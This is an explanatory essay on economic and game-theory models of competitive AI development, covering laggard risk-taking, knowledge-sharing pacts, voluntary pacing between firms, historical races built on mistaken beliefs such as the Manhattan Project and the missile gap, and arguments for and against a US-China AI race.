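Economists studied how trailing contestants behave long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) analyses a contest in which two rivals choose how variable their progress will be, without changing its average. Patient rivals play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Erratic progress gives a laggard a chance to jump ahead that steady progress would not, and the laggard has little more to lose if it falls further back.

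*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) finds that a laggard may even prefer a less promising line of research because the leader is following the better one. If both followed the same line and it succeeded, the leader would still be in front. By choosing a different line, the laggard falls further behind on average but keeps some chance of overtaking.

Research on patent races found that a follower may quit rather than take greater risks. In a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, and in later work by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, even a slight lead can make the follower drop out at once, because it sees no point in paying for research if it expects to lose.

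*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) combines the two responses. The title refers to the long, desperate throw a losing American football team makes at the end of a game. In the model, two contestants pay a running cost to stay in, and only the current leader can win the prize at any moment. Each can advance steadily or make a risky move that might push it forward or set it back. The follower gambles until the gap reaches a certain size, and then quits. It gambles even when the risky move is worse on average than steady progress, because if both contestants advanced steadily, the gap would never close and the follower would keep paying the running cost with no chance of winning.

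A bigger prize keeps the follower gambling from further behind, though the effect is fairly weak. In one case that Liu solves exactly, raising the leader's expected winnings from 10 times to 100 times its running costs only doubles the gap at which the follower quits. The large revenues that investors expect from AI could therefore keep some distant laggards in the race, but the high cost of computing power makes this less likely.

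These results do not carry over directly to AI safety. When Liu's follower gambles and fails, it falls further behind and nobody else suffers. As Fudenberg and Koh note, research in the older patent-race models creates no common danger either. A developer that skips safety tests risks a disaster that would hurt it too, so it will gamble only if losing the race is bad enough by comparison. AI models therefore need enmity between developers to explain the gamble, whereas the older models did not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race tended to keep making unsafe choices when they fell behind, but each player's choices risked a setback only for that player.

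### Why the leader may hurry too

A reckless laggard gives the leader a new reason to hurry, because winning soon would prevent the laggard from ever deploying its dangerous system. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a preventive attack, in which a state strikes first because it expects its position to worsen.

To include this response in the invented example, suppose that the laggard just behind is so careless that its system would cause a disaster half the time. If the leader is careful, it wins with probability 60%, and being careful is worth 0.64 to it at an enmity of 0.8. By hurrying, it could win with probability 80%, but with a 15% chance that its own system causes a disaster. Hurrying is worth 0.70, so the leader hurries, and the total risk of disaster rises from 20% to 22%. If the laggard had been careful, the leader would have won 90% of the time without hurrying, and would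 have had little reason to hurry.

If the leader's system had a 10% chance of causing a disaster instead of 15%, its haste would have reduced the total risk from 20% to 18%, because some of the leader's extra wins would have replaced much more dangerous wins by the laggard. The leader's motive is the same in both cases, so a leader may sincerely claim that it must hurry to prevent something worse, whether or not the claim is true.

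Liu finds that when the follower is close to quitting, the leader may also take a risk it would otherwise avoid, to try to widen the gap enough to end the contest. At that point its lead is so large that it would probably still win if the risk failed. The leader does this only if the risky move is somewhat better on average than steady progress.

### When a safety advance raises the risk

Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can backfire through risk compensation, just as drivers may go faster on a road with better crash barriers. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads by one level. If the strongest version either state can build causes a disaster in 21% of attempts, both states wait. If the laggard then catches up, they deploy the weaker version, which has a 5% risk of disaster.

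Suppose that researchers reduce the risk of the strongest version to 16%. Both states then deploy the strongest version they have at once. With the example's other settings unchanged, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements would lower it again, but even if the strongest version became as safe as the weaker one, the chance of disaster would be about 5%, slightly higher than at the start.

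Safety research backfires in this way only if competitors are holding back their strongest technology. When enmity is high, they are more likely to be deploying it already, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. Partial safety advances are therefore most troublesome among rivals who are cautious and not especially hostile. Stafford and colleagues give the example of armed forces that have avoided fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. If the weapons became slightly more reliable, these forces might start using them while the danger was still large.

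AI companies release many of their strongest models to the public, so the problem may be small for those products. The problem is more plausible for restricted models, such as GPT-6 Cyber. Better safeguards might persuade OpenAI to sell that model more widely, and total misuse could then rise even if each customer became less likely to misuse it.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version of a technology safer so that states choose it over a more powerful one. They do not conclude that researchers should stop working on safety.

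### Sharing knowledge to keep the laggard out

If the danger comes from a laggard that is close but frustrated, other countries could help it catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues mention both possibilities but are wary of them. They would rather reduce enmity, because in their model more enmity often raises the risk and never lowers it.

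In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) instead propose a bargain like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. They ask whether a similar exchange could prevent a race to "transformative AI", which they model as a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

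Two states do research that produces useful small discoveries and, eventually, a breakthrough. Research costs money, and it sometimes causes a failure that harms both states. Under a pact between them, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, they go back to competing permanently.

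The leader can then be sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader experiments, and the laggard receives only technology the leader has already tested.

Whether both sides will keep to the pact depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one worked example, the pact holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". The effect appears when small discoveries are frequent and moderately valuable, any one of them is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and it matters a great deal who makes the breakthrough first.

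Surprisingly, high stakes help the pact hold in this case. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the loss is only 1, the leader will not share at any gap, because it has too little to lose from a race. If the small discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out, with or without a pact. If they are worth too much, both states will want to do their own research, and the pact will not hold at any gap.

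The leader could offer money instead of sharing knowledge, but the gap would then keep growing. Once the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that expected this would start racing before it was too late, and a leader that expected the laggard to race anyway might never pay. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Payments work in some cases where sharing fails, particularly when discoveries are rare and the gap grows slowly.

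The possibility of cheating does not always rule out a pact. Stafford and Trager find that a laggard able to do research in secret may still prefer to keep the pact if the breakthrough is far off or failures are likely or severe. They also consider a leader that can hide its discoveries, in which case the two sides can agree that it will share one piece of knowledge every fixed number of periods. A run of bad luck can end this arrangement, because the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

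The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose final text the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, is a precedent for the pact. The first American and Soviet drafts would only have stopped the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager partly credit the treaty, along with the protection that nuclear powers offer their allies.

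The historical evidence is mixed. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to trading civilian nuclear help for restraint when it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some studies find that countries that receive such help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, since civilian and weapons programmes use much of the same knowledge, though one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. A pact on AI would face the same difficulty if the discoveries the leader shared also brought the laggard closer to the breakthrough.

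The pact also depends on the kind of laggard that *Safety Not Guaranteed* identifies as dangerous. The pact holds because the laggard could start racing again, so if the pact broke down, the leader would face a capable rival with a grievance. The leader may also have less to offer than it does in the model. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, Chinese laboratories already stay closer to American ones by following their work, so they may be getting some of what a pact would give them without promising anything in return.

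Stafford and Trager count only the two competitors' gains and losses. They acknowledge that a pact that suits both competitors might not suit everyone else. For the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on research might be better for humanity. For very beneficial ones, the public might lose more from the delay than it gains from a less intense race.

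## The view that fear of a shared disaster restrains competitors

Rivals may also slow down without a pact if a disaster would ruin all of them, because each then has a selfish reason to avoid causing one. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to pace its most advanced models, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the call. Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

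Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other constantly and can change speed at any time. A firm that slows down can therefore speed up again if its rival does not slow down too.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate *g* below full speed.

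A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard (the chance of a disaster per unit of time) then either stays constant or grows as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A pause does not end the danger at once, because the firm's existing systems remain above the threshold until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

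The racing strategy is to go at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are. When two firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race on because they would lose too much by waiting.

A firm that is behind keeps racing even under the pacing strategy. The leader may pause at once or extend its lead a little first, and it then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety is far behind, the leader may never pause. The lagging firm adds no danger by racing, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. Its racing also makes a pause more attractive to the leader, because its rival will catch up sooner.

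This view is favorable to laggards. Both firms have the same rising threshold, so a laggard that reaches a given capability after the leader is at least as safe as the leader was at that capability. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, the laggard is dangerous because it understands its technology less well.

### When restraint pays

Suppose that the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year with no danger. At a discount rate of *r*, each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard λ, each firm is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times its current profit. Pacing is therefore worth more to both when

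λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, the hazard must exceed 0.10 a year for pacing to be worth more than racing. At a discount rate of 30%, a firm is worth five years of its current profit if both pace. If both race, it is worth four years' profit at a hazard of 0.15 and 6.7 years' at 0.05. When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

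This comparison is between both firms racing and both firms pacing. Passing the bar makes pacing a possible equilibrium, but it does not rule out racing, because neither firm can choose its rival's speed. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and the hazard is 0.15. A year of racing then has a 14% chance of ending in disaster. If both firms pace for that year instead, all their later profits are about 10% lower, which is better than taking that risk. But if a leader paces for a year and its rival never slows down, the leader's later profits are 22% lower because it loses ground to its rival. That is worse than a 14% chance of losing everything, so the leader would rather race.

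Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 in this example. There are three possibilities:

- **Below 0.10**, the firms race. Two level firms cannot keep up permanent pacing.
- **From 0.10 to 0.25**, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- **Above 0.25**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will.

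Below the lower bar, threats do not deter racing. A firm that starts racing when the two are level is never behind, so however its rival responds, it earns at least as much as it would if both raced. Between the bars, a simple threat is enough. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either one races.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between the two bars in which one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader paces until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival paces once the two are level, the same formulas give about 0.370. The leader therefore loses little if restraint fails and gains much more if it works, so it should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will pace. That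 figure depends on the numbers chosen, and a firm with a longer lead would have more to lose, but voluntary restraint looks less naive here than in models where everyone moves once.

But cooperation between the firms does not always protect the public. In part of the middle range, including the example with a hazard of 0.15, both firms can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

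### Too little fear

Firms race when the danger is low compared with the profits from going faster, and hold back when it is high. A danger that is low by this measure can still be large. At a hazard of 0.05 a year, a disaster has a 5% chance of happening in the first year and a 39% chance within ten years. The firms in the example would still race, because they count only their own losses.

Both firms in the model also know the hazard, whereas real managers have to guess it. If the true figure were 0.30 and they believed it was 0.05, they would race when an accurate estimate would have stopped them. One optimistic company might be enough to create this danger. If it races from a level start, its system becomes the most advanced, so its rival cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down.

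Safety research can make racing more or less likely. If the threshold rises at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two bars in the example fall to 0.04 and 0.10, so a hazard of 0.15 is high enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. Firms gain less by going beyond the threshold when it rises nearly as fast as they advance. But research that only made it less dangerous to exceed the threshold would lower the hazard, perhaps enough that the firms preferred to race. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect, in which a partial safety advance encouraged states to deploy.

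Even very fast safety research may not prevent a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to full speed, if the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance beyond it. Patience helps deter racing in this case, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

The model probably differs most from the real industry in how it treats the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know where the threshold is and see each other's progress immediately, though pacing is harder to sustain if progress is hidden. Real companies disagree about how much capability current safety methods can handle, so two companies that sincerely wanted to pace might still stop at different points, and each might think the other was cheating.

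### What customers can punish

Developers may also take care because unsafe products sell badly. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), safer and more useful systems tend to have a higher market value and to cause fewer accidents that the developer has to pay for. A company sure of being first would therefore invest in safety to the extent that customers, courts and regulators rewarded it.

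A bank whose AI agent sends payments to the wrong accounts will look for another supplier. It has much less reason to leave if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital, because the bank has lost nothing. The hospital can't take its business elsewhere either if it was never a customer.

*The Role of Cooperation* accepts this limit. A developer has a stronger incentive to be careful when it bears more of the harm it causes, but competition can still push its spending on safety below what it would otherwise choose. A developer that expects to lose the market by arriving late may release a faulty product and hope to fix it before too many customers leave.

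Customers therefore discourage faults that hurt them, and fear of a shared disaster discourages failures that would destroy the developer. Neither does much to prevent serious harm to outsiders that the developer would survive. A model that helped criminals shut down a city's hospitals might be such a case. Legal liability could provide some of the missing restraint, but it would come from the courts rather than from the competitors themselves.

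### The race against a German bomb

Some competitors might hold back simply because they learned that nobody was racing them. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives two historical examples of people who rushed to build dangerous weapons because they were wrong about their opponents.

His first example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. After German scientists became the first to split a heavy atom, Szilárd feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to press for an American atomic programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. The programme cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year.

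Germany decided against a similar effort in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists who advised him thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. It would also have needed workers and raw materials that the arms factories were short of. Finally, Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

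Igniting the atmosphere would have been a shared disaster, since it would have killed the winners too. American physicists also worried about this. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, and calculations by Hans Bethe and others persuaded the group that the fire could not spread. They tested the first bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945.

The episode only modestly supports the idea that fear restrains rivals. In Germany, the practical objections alone would probably have been enough. In America, the fear led people to check the danger carefully, and they went ahead when the answer was reassuring. That was reasonable because physics could settle the question. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a system far more capable than today's would stay under control.

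By 1944, some people on the Manhattan Project could have known that they had no competitor. That autumn the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and he resigned, the only scientist to do so. Officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling colleagues why he had left. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test.

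Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because the United States would have found it hard to justify spending so much on the project in peacetime. This is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, but it is hard to dispute that the project hastened the bomb.

### A missile gap that did not exist

Belfield's second example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In 1958, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there, believing that he was helping to prevent a nuclear war. A new estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty.

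The number changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet aims as well as Soviet strength. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the three years since its first successful test but had chosen not to. He concluded that it had probably also been wrong to see the Soviet Union as a Hitler-like enemy bent on world conquest. In the terms of the race models, he had overestimated both how close the rival was and how much enmity was warranted.

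Belfield draws three lessons for people who work on AI. First, they should confirm that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. He suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power go, and what governments spend. Second, they should be wary of secrecy, which helped belief in the missile gap survive because the government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. Third, scientists should remember that such projects cannot succeed without them.

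Readers of the essay raised two good objections. The first was that Belfield relied on hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and coming second to Hitler would have had appalling consequences. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to begin. The second was that he had picked cases that suited him. American intelligence also underestimated a rival when it expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one in 1949, four years after the war. Belfield replied that he meant to show only that mistaken races happen, not how often.

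More worryingly, neither programme in Belfield's cases stopped after people learned the truth, as Rotblat did in 1944 and the American government did in 1961. Belfield thinks ending a sprint is probably harder than never starting one, because many people and organisations have a stake in it once it is under way.

### Doubts about the race with China

Some writers think Americans make a similar mistake about Chinese AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population, and does not mention artificial general intelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into a single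 project, which a national sprint would require.

This is good evidence about the Chinese state, and it is consistent with the doubts that Rendall and colleagues expressed. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence, though they have far less money to spend on it than their American rivals.

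Transformer also shows who has gained from claims of a race with China. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The campaign's website warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Such claims may still be true, but officials who hear them mainly from companies that want money or lighter rules have reason to look for other evidence.

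The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, accept that the United States and China are competing but deny that either can win, because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race. A leader's discoveries also leak to its pursuers. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But o1's success showed that letting a model reason at length before answering was worthwhile, and DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that the United States might not keep superintelligence to itself for long, just as it could not keep the atomic bomb to itself.

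If this is right, a lead in AI is less decisive than governments suppose, and competitors have less reason to take risks for it. But Arbel and Tokson concede that some technical leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. They also consider an intelligence explosion, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. This is the least certain part of their case, because nobody yet knows how much AI can speed up its own development.

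### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Talk of an AI race may be dangerous in its own right. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They worry that either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and bring countries into conflict. They acknowledge that the narrative partly reflects real changes, such as competition for a small pool of researchers and China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI. They look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

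It may matter little to the public, though, whether the race is real, since a company that believes in it will skip the same tests either way. A false belief in a race can also create a real competitor. Arbel and Tokson describe how this happens between states, in what political scientists call a security dilemma. One country invests in AI out of fear, the other sees this as a sign of aggression and invests too, and each can then point to the other's spending as proof that it was right.

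A collection of essays from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge contains a similar warning. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the idea of a race is powerful mainly because it can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

Fudenberg and Koh's model helps show when that could happen. If two firms are level at the threshold and the hazard is below the lower bar, they will race regardless of what they have heard about each other. If the hazard is between the two bars, each races only if it expects the other to race, and both would prefer to pace. Careless talk therefore does the most damage among competitors who fear a disaster enough to hold back if their rivals do, but not enough to hold back alone.

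Some anecdotal evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects the debate in China. The US government published its AI Action Plan in the summer of 2025, during a large AI conference in Shanghai. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had complained that this line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

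Evidence might correct a false belief, but only if people trust the evidence. In 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stocks. But Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union broke the treaty itself and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

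## The view that some risk is worth taking to stop a worse rival

People who favour racing accept that haste in AI is dangerous, but think it would be more dangerous to let a hostile or careless rival develop advanced AI first. They could point to the Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning about restraint.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He calls controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic". But he also expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he thinks the survival of the free world depends on who builds it.

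He thinks a lead can also improve safety. Rendall and colleagues quote his suggestion that the United States could "cash in" parts of its lead by doing extra work on alignment when progress is fastest. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, but that a lead of one or two months would be very different. ChinaTalk's estimate of the present lead, six to seven months, falls between the two.

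Executives and officials have made similar arguments. In a 2023 essay quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei now wants the industry to pace itself, but only as far as the American lead allows. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that actions that "slow geopolitical rivals" are important, and in September President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

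Others argue that if careful developers hold back, they leave AI development to careless ones. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the think tank pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

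### Ten per cent against twenty

The argument has four premises:

- The rival will not stop, whatever its competitors do.
- Its victory would be very bad, because it is hostile or because it is careless.
- Going faster changes who wins.
- The danger that haste adds is smaller than the harm it prevents.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing but gives an example of why a government might race. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. The US government thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, which means an enmity of 1. Building therefore lowers the chance of an outcome this bad from 20% to 10%.

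For someone who cared only about losing control, holding back would be safer if a Chinese system were just as hard to control. It would leave a risk of only 2% (a tenth of 20%), and building would carry five times that risk. The risks would be equal only if China had a 50% chance of losing control of its system. The argument that a rival is careless can therefore persuade people who don't mind who wins, but in this example the rival has to be at least five times as careless. The argument that a rival is hostile applies even if the rival is equally careful, but it persuades only people who fear that rival.

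Suppose that China reasons the same way and builds its own system, and that the two countries are evenly matched. The United States has a 50% chance of losing the race and a 5% chance of winning it and then losing control of its system. Its chance of the worst outcome is now 55%, and so is China's. Each government wanted to halve a 20% risk, but together they have nearly tripled it. Neither can lower its risk by stopping alone, because the other would then be certain to win.

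This matters even if China's response is uncertain. With these numbers, building is no longer worthwhile for the United States if it makes China more than about 22% likely to build as well, which is barely more than the 20% chance that worried the United States.

### Whether the rival would stop

*Against racing to AGI* argues that no country's rival is certain to race, and that racing can provoke a rival to do the same. It takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025, the paper reported little sign that a race had begun, since researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and developers still released many leading models for anyone to download. Supporters of racing regard reliance on cooperation as naive, and if they wait for proof that China is racing, that proof may come too late.

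Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, examine how far each country's choice should depend on the other's. In their model, published by RAND, two equally capable countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives safety less priority. The first to build AGI gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If only one country hurries, the careful one wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either hurries, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that hurries against a careful rival therefore gains an expected (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

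Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that hurrying gains a country 2. If *c* is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each hurries whatever the other does and gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get if neither hurried. If *c* is 3, each prefers the normal pace when the other keeps to it. But if one hurries, the other does better by hurrying too, getting 3 instead of 1.

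This last result holds however large *c* is, because both countries suffer all of it as soon as either hurries. The model therefore favours the racers by assuming that a second reckless programme adds no danger to the first, when in reality it might add a good deal. Roussel and colleagues use a different model, in which a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm it suffers from the catastrophe can exceed what it could gain by winning. If leaders fear the catastrophe enough, each state pauses even if its rival does not. If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. But the model also includes the situation that the American Enterprise Institute warned about, in which a frightened leading state pauses and a trailing state races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

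Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which both countries would rather hold back together than race alone. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too, so inspections would not need to be perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a country would need to be more than 50% confident.

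Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that states care above all about survival. If so, a state that knew its rival was holding back would have no reason to take the risk. But they quote Amodei's 2024 proposal that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that valued superiority for its own sake might race even against a rival that had stopped.

Supporters of racing also doubt that anyone could check whether a rival was keeping a promise to stop. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or do it with far less computing power.

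A country could also try to stop a rival by threatening to sabotage the rival's data centres, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed. *Against racing to AGI* says such threats might buy time. But if projects became hard to sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, and a mistaken belief about what a data centre was doing could start a war between nuclear powers.

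### What an American victory would bring

In the example of 10% against 20%, the United States treats Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton disagreed with that kind of judgement. Discussing the danger that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If Chinese dominance were only a third as bad as extinction, the United States would treat a 20% chance of it as equivalent to a less than 7% chance of extinction. That is lower than the 10% chance of losing control, so the United States would hold back.

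Aschenbrenner would probably answer that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. People have outlived every tyranny so far, but they might not outlive one whose machines could detect and crush any opposition. That possibility makes an enmity close to 1 easier to defend than it was in Compton's day.

But the same fear applies to the winner's own government. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overwhelm every foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it power over everyone else at home. That would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner relies on the American constitution's checks and balances to prevent this, but they have never been tested against anyone with that much power. An American victory could still be much better than a Chinese one, but the racers cannot assume it would be safe just because the technology works.

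### Theft, sabotage and the value of a lead

Racing is pointless if it doesn't change who ends up with the advantage. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. A slightly better system might not be enough, and rivals could stay close by stealing the leader's models, which no major AI company can yet protect from a determined state, or by sabotaging its data centres.

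Aschenbrenner agrees about the theft. He complains that American laboratories are handing their most important secrets to the Chinese Communist Party, and he wants much tighter security. But Katzke and Futerman argue that while successful spying lets China keep up with the American programme, if the spying fails, China may see attacking before the programme is finished as its only way to avoid permanent subjection. They conclude that China would refrain from attacking only if it thought it might win the race. The race would then have to be close, and the United States would not have the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety.

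This may overstate the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, at least until an intelligence explosion was clearly under way. But leaders who dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would also have little reason to race for it.

### Spending the lead on safety

A lead in AI can be used to improve safety only if the leader is willing to slow down. Suppose the United States leads China by six months and spends three of them on alignment. China is then only three months behind, and the fear that justified the race becomes a reason not to spend more time on alignment. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the present US government would make this trade, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

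*Against racing to AGI* adds that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test that reveals a dangerous tendency achieves little if the company has to release the model anyway. Moving faster also leaves safety researchers less time to learn, as in Gan's model.

The racers' best argument is that safety research needs advanced systems. Researchers cannot be sure that what they learn from weak models will apply to strong ones, and they hope that strong models will eventually do some of the research. A slowdown would therefore delay safety along with capability. This is a good reason not to stop too early, but it does not show that the fastest pace is the safest. Some of the work needed to reduce the risk also has little to do with models. For example, negotiators would need time to agree on a treaty that kept the loser of the race from going to war, however capable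 the models were.

If the main worry is a careless rival, a country could instead help that rival be careful. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods for the same reason, since no state gains if its rival loses control. But Stafford and colleagues' warning still applies, because a partial improvement might lead cautious rivals to deploy.

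### Risk without consent

Even if all four premises were true, a company or government would not necessarily have the right to act on them. Most of the people a disaster would kill have no say in the decision. Governments take risks on their citizens' behalf, as nuclear powers do when they rely on deterrence, and voters in a democracy can remove them. But an American election does not give anyone permission to risk lives in Brazil or Kenya, and a company's directors have no public mandate.

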